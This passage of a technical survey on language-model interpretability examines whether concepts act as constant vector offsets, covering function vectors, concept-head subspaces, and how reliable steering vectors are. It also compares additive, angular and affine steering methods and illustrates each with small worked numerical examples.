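| Country → capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word → capitalised word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Verb → past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The typical rank of the correct capital improved from about 10th to about 3rd. When the researchers tested the same vector on US states, the correct capital's typical rank improved from about 17th to 4th.

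Subtracting a constant offset should have the opposite effect to adding it. On a task whose answers were capitalised colour words, removing the last third of the feed-forward parts cut accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero.

A short calculation shows what such a vector can contribute. If w is the output vector for a word, the word's score after the addition is

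(x + o) · w = x · w + o · w

The term o · w is the same whichever country the hidden state represents. The vector can therefore raise the scores of all capitals and lower those of all countries, but it can't single out Beijing for China. Suppose the scores for China's hidden state are 10 for "China", 7 for "Beijing" and 3 for "Warsaw", and the vector adds 2 to each capital and subtracts 4 from each country. "Beijing" then leads with 9, followed by "China" with 6 and "Warsaw" with 5. The same vector would give "Warsaw" the top score for Poland if "Warsaw" already scored high there.

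The calculation is exact only for an addition after the last layer, whereas in the experiment the added vector could still affect the attention parts of layers 19 to 23. The results still fit this account, since the right capital already ranked about 10th before the intervention, and one of the errors was Vienna as the capital of Armenia. As the constant-offset claim predicts, the offset supplies the change from country to capital, and the starting point supplies the country.

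Merullo and colleagues did not find the same pattern for relations in which several words share an answer. An exact offset v can't represent these relations, because if Balzac + v and Hugo + v both equal "French", then Balzac and Hugo must have the same state. The stage in which the word from the question ranks first was missing for people and their nationalities, countries and their languages, and animals and their categories. GPT2-Medium still answered 73.2% of the nationality questions and 71.2% of the language questions correctly, so it must have another way to recall these facts. The stage was also mostly missing for plurals of nouns, although each noun has only one plural. For all of these relations, the evidence comes from observing the layers, not from inserting vectors.

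The pattern also disappeared when the prompt contained the answer. In BLOOM, the largest model, removing 24 feed-forward parts lowered accuracy on the colour task by 73 percentage points when the answer wasn't in the prompt, but by only 17 points when the model could copy it. The vectors therefore help the models recall what they learned in training, while copying depends mainly on attention.

Merullo and colleagues ran their detailed interventions on one small model, at layers they chose by hand. In the larger GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had weaker effects. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) later developed a theory of how training could produce this kind of arithmetic.

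### Whether one vector works in every format

A task can also have a different vector in each prompt format. Opiełka and colleagues studied "function vectors", which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of certain attention heads on prompts that illustrate a task. Adding the antonym vector to the model's activations as it processes the prompt "fast:" makes it answer "slow".

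Function vectors for antonyms were similar in English and French, but changed when the questions became multiple-choice. The multiple-choice vectors for antonyms were more like the multiple-choice vectors for naming a word's category than like the vectors for open questions about antonyms. Function vectors therefore depend on the form of the question as well as the concept.

The concept vectors described above were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model prompts that mixed antonym and translation examples, then added the antonym vector. This pushed the model towards antonyms, even when the vector came from French or multiple-choice prompts. But the concept vectors worked best when scaled to ten times their natural length, and they had a much weaker effect than function vectors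 when the prompt contained no examples.

The vectors for the "next" and "previous" tasks were not stable but depended on whether the items came from familiar lists, such as the weekdays, or from arbitrary sequences of words or letters.

### Parallelograms that appear after a transformation

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for word2vec's parallelograms more directly, by applying the parallelogram rule to the internal states of words in Llama-2-7b. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the state at the word's last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest state was Beijing's. The candidates were only the words used in the task, which made the test easier than a search through a whole vocabulary, but they included the question words, which made it harder.

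The rule gave the right word 47% of the time when applied to the raw states. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other information in the states, such as spelling and sound, was interfering. They used attention heads that copy words to remove much of its influence.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The slides for *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) explain how to tell them apart. Llama splits "cardinals" into several tokens, including "card" and "inals". The researchers took a head's output from a prompt where the model was about to repeat "cardinals" and copied it into an unrelated prompt. Output from a token head made "card" more likely as the next token, while output from a concept head made "inals" more likely one token later.

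Each head multiplies the states it reads by a matrix V and the result by a matrix O. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Feucht and colleagues multiplied every word's state by the matrix L before applying the parallelogram rule, which raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, this was about as accurate as asking the model after showing it five examples. A second matrix, built from token heads, worked better for relations that change a word's spelling. For pairs such as "code" and "coding", accuracy was about 30% with raw states and 80% with the token matrix, according to their project page.

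The best matrix depended on the relation:

| Relation | Where the rule worked best |
|---|---|
| Countries and capitals, family words | Concept heads |
| Verbs and present participles | Token heads |
| Nouns and plurals | Worked with either |
| Verbs and their "-s" forms | Token heads only |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | No advantage over summing all heads |

The rule did poorly on opposites, as expected for a symmetric relation. For verb forms, the nearest state often belonged to a word in the question, the same error that word2vec makes when the question words are allowed as answers.

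The paper notes that both matrices have full rank, which means that they discard no direction completely. In the slides, Feucht concludes that the concept matrix therefore can't be projecting onto a true subspace, although the paper's title describes the transformed states as lying in "subspaces". Reducing the concept matrix to the strongest 256 of its 4,096 directions left accuracy about the same, and reducing it further didn't help.

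This matters because a full-rank square matrix can't turn an imperfect parallelogram into an exact one. It can only make the imperfection small compared with the distances between words. Suppose that a state has one coordinate for country or capital, one for Greek or Chinese, and one for the number of letters:

| | Greece | Athens | China | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | (0, 0, 6) | (1, 0, 6) | (0, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 7) |

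Then Athens − Greece + China is (1, 1, 5), which is 2 away from Beijing but only 1 away from China. If we divide the third coordinate of every vector by 10, the result is (1, 1, 0.5), which is 0.2 away from Beijing and still 1 away from China, so the rule succeeds without discarding anything. The cosine similarity between the two offsets rises from 0.45 to 0.98.

Word length distorts parallelograms in real models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for parallelograms among the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2b and at first found "mostly noise". They then examined the model's own states for word pairs from several relations, and most of the supposed parallelograms were badly distorted. In the earliest layer, the main direction of variation among the offsets reflected the difference in length between the last tokens of the two words.

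They reduced such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate groups while keeping the members of each group close together. Each group here was the set of offsets for one relation. After projection onto these directions, the offsets for a relation clustered much more tightly, and examples such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came closer to forming a parallelogram or trapezoid.

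This evidence is weaker than Feucht and colleagues' because the method searches for the pattern it then displays. When there are more dimensions than examples, discriminant analysis can separate even arbitrary groups, so the result needs to be confirmed on unseen pairs. Feucht and colleagues took their matrix from the model's weights, not from the analogies, although they did choose the best layer for each task.

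These findings limit the constant-offset claim to part of the state. The full offset from Greece to Athens contains a component that other country-capital pairs share and another that reflects spelling, length and other peculiarities of the two words. The model can still use the shared component, because an attention head reads the state only through its own matrices. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the offset from Greece to Athens in the transformed space may be the same kind of vector that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT2-Medium. The two sets of results come from different models, so testing this would require applying both methods to one model. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) makes a similar proposal about tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt, but doesn't explain how the model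 identifies the task.

### Steering vectors and their reliability

A steering vector is an offset that a researcher computes and adds to change a model's behaviour. To make a model write more positive reviews, for example, we can record its internal states for positive and negative texts and subtract the averages:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

As the model generates text, we then replace each state x in a chosen layer with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If positive sentiment were a constant offset, this would turn every negative state into its positive counterpart. But the method only requires the average positive and negative states to differ, and it often improves behaviour on average without working for every input.

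*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs in 40 datasets. The effects varied widely, and some inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. For example, if a vector raised the score of the intended answer by 3 for 70% of inputs and lowered it by 1 for the rest, the average effect would still be positive, at 1.8. The amount of variation within each dataset was moderately correlated (0.47) between Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, so the unreliability is partly a property of the behaviour or the dataset and not just of one model.

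Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training data that predict which vectors will work. This master's thesis uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One predictor was how closely the difference within each training pair agreed in direction with the steering vector. The other was how well the positive and negative states separated along the vector. A standard measure of this separation is

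d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / σ

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and σ is their spread. Behaviours with higher agreement and better separation were more reliably steerable.

Differences can agree perfectly even when the two groups overlap, as in the earlier example of a concept that moves one embedding from 0 to 1 and another from 1.5 to 2.5. Braun's results therefore link reliable steering both to a shared direction and to how well the groups separate along it. Braun attributes the unreliable cases to behaviours that a single straight line approximates badly. The correlations fit this explanation, but noisy training pairs that differ in more than the intended behaviour would also explain them.

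Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This is possible because adding a small vector v to the state changes an output score by approximately g · v, where g lists how sensitive the score is to each coordinate of the state. If g is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) have the same effect, although they are 63° apart. A steering vector that works may therefore not be the direction in which the model represents the concept.

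### Adding compared with rotating

Adding a vector to a state changes both the state's direction and its length. Several methods instead turn the state towards or away from a concept and keep its length fixed. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects states from the unwanted side of a dividing plane to the other side, which preserves their length, and then adjusts the angle. It uses one plane per layer, which takes far less memory than a separate matrix for every state.

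*Angular Steering* (2025) shows that adding an offset to a model's state is closely related to rotating the state. If we add αv to a state x and rescale the result to the length of x, we turn x towards v by less than 180°, within the plane that contains both. If we instead remove the part of x that lies along v and rescale, we turn x until it is at a right angle to v. Many language models rescale their states before each layer's computations, so differences in length have a limited effect on later layers.

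This kind of turning is weak evidence that a concept is a rotation, because each state turns in its own plane, much as sentence embeddings do in RISE.

Addition and turning differ when states have different lengths. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two states are (0, 1) and (0, 4). Adding v turns the short state by 45° but the long one by only 14°. To give both a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, we have to add 0.75v to the short state and 3v to the long one, which gives (0.75, 1) and (3, 4). Turning the original states to the same angle without changing their lengths gives (0.6, 0.8) and (2.4, 3.2).

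Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length by comparing six methods:

| Method | Keeps the length | Same final angle for every state |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Add as much as each state needs | No | Yes |
| Turn to a target angle | Yes | Yes |
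| Turn by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Turn to a target angle, then scale | No | Yes |

They used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, including two on the sentiment of film reviews. All the methods used the same direction, computed from 256 pairs of positive and negative texts.

To find out whether the concepts were recorded in the direction or the length of the states, they trained linear probes on the states, on the states scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling made almost no difference to accuracy, and the probes trained only on length did little better than guessing. A concept could still vary in strength along a shared direction, because moving along that direction also changes the angle of the state, as when (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), so the strength can still be read after scaling.

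The length of the model's internal states affected the quality of its text. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to ordinary text. At the strongest setting, where the state and the concept had a cosine similarity of 0.7, making the states 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Lengthening the states reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little effect on the intended behaviour. Preserving length exactly, which is the usual argument for rotations, is therefore not always best. The tests used only one random seed and two splits of the data.

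*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that turning every state to the same angle can also disturb unrelated information, because a state almost perpendicular to the concept has to make a large turn. It therefore sets a lower target for such states.

Combining several vectors raises a separate problem when they aren't orthogonal. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone 0.46. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the concise and expert vectors moves a state by only 0.55 along each, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves it by 1.46 along each. *ORBIT* proposes a joint rotation to fix this. The right weights can also correct for the overlap, so it doesn't refute additivity. For example, adding 1.82 times both the concise and expert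 vectors moves the state by 1 along each.

### Affine steering and the spread of the states

Affine steering also changes how widely the states are spread. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that matching the target group's mean is enough to stop affine classifiers from telling the steered states from that group. The smallest change that does this, measured by squared distance, is a translation by μ₂ − μ₁, the usual steering vector. Nonlinear classifiers may still tell the groups apart, for instance because one is more spread out.

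The paper therefore proposes a map called MiMiC that also matches the covariance, which records the spread in every direction and how the coordinates vary together. For normally distributed states with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the map that moves them the least is

T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

With a single coordinate, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose negative reviews have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while positive reviews have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A translation moves −1 to 2 and 1 to 4. The affine map moves them to 1 and 5, which reproduces the wider spread of the positive reviews.

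If the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map is a translation. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that mean-difference steering implicitly assumes equal covariances. Comparing the covariances also tests the constant-offset claim. If every positive state differs from its negative counterpart by the same vector, the two groups must have the same covariance. Unequal covariances would refute the claim, provided that the two groups of texts differ only in sentiment.

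Equal covariances would not confirm that the map is a translation. If the negative states are spread equally in all directions around the origin, a quarter turn leaves their distribution unchanged. A quarter turn followed by a translation then produces the same positive distribution as the translation alone, but sends each review's state to a different place. Determining which map connects a particular review to its positive counterpart requires counterfactual pairs, because different maps can match the two groups of states.

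### Whether the model itself computes by adding

An offset can work over a limited range even if the model uses a different geometry. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), and the model reads the day from the angle. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) changes Monday to Tuesday exactly. Adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which the model would still read as Thursday because its angle is closest to Thursday's. An experiment that started only from Monday would therefore wrongly suggest that "next day" is a fixed offset. Any smooth computation responds almost linearly to small changes, so a weak steering vector can succeed however the model responds to larger ones.

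A successful addition shows that the offset is sufficient to produce the change for the inputs and strengths tested. To show that a model computes by translation, we need evidence about the vectors it adds by itself. Merullo and colleagues come closer to this than steering experiments do, because their vectors are outputs of the model's own layers. On ordinary questions without an example, replacing the last feed-forward outputs with their vector also raised the share of capitals that GPT2-Medium gave immediately from 5.6% to 33.0%.

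Still, a vector from a question about Poland could work for China even if the model normally adds a different vector for China. A direct test would compare the vectors that the same layer adds for many countries. If they were nearly equal, the layer would be translating the states by a nearly constant offset. If they shared only one component, the Poland vector could still work for China through that component, even though the model computed a different vector for each country.
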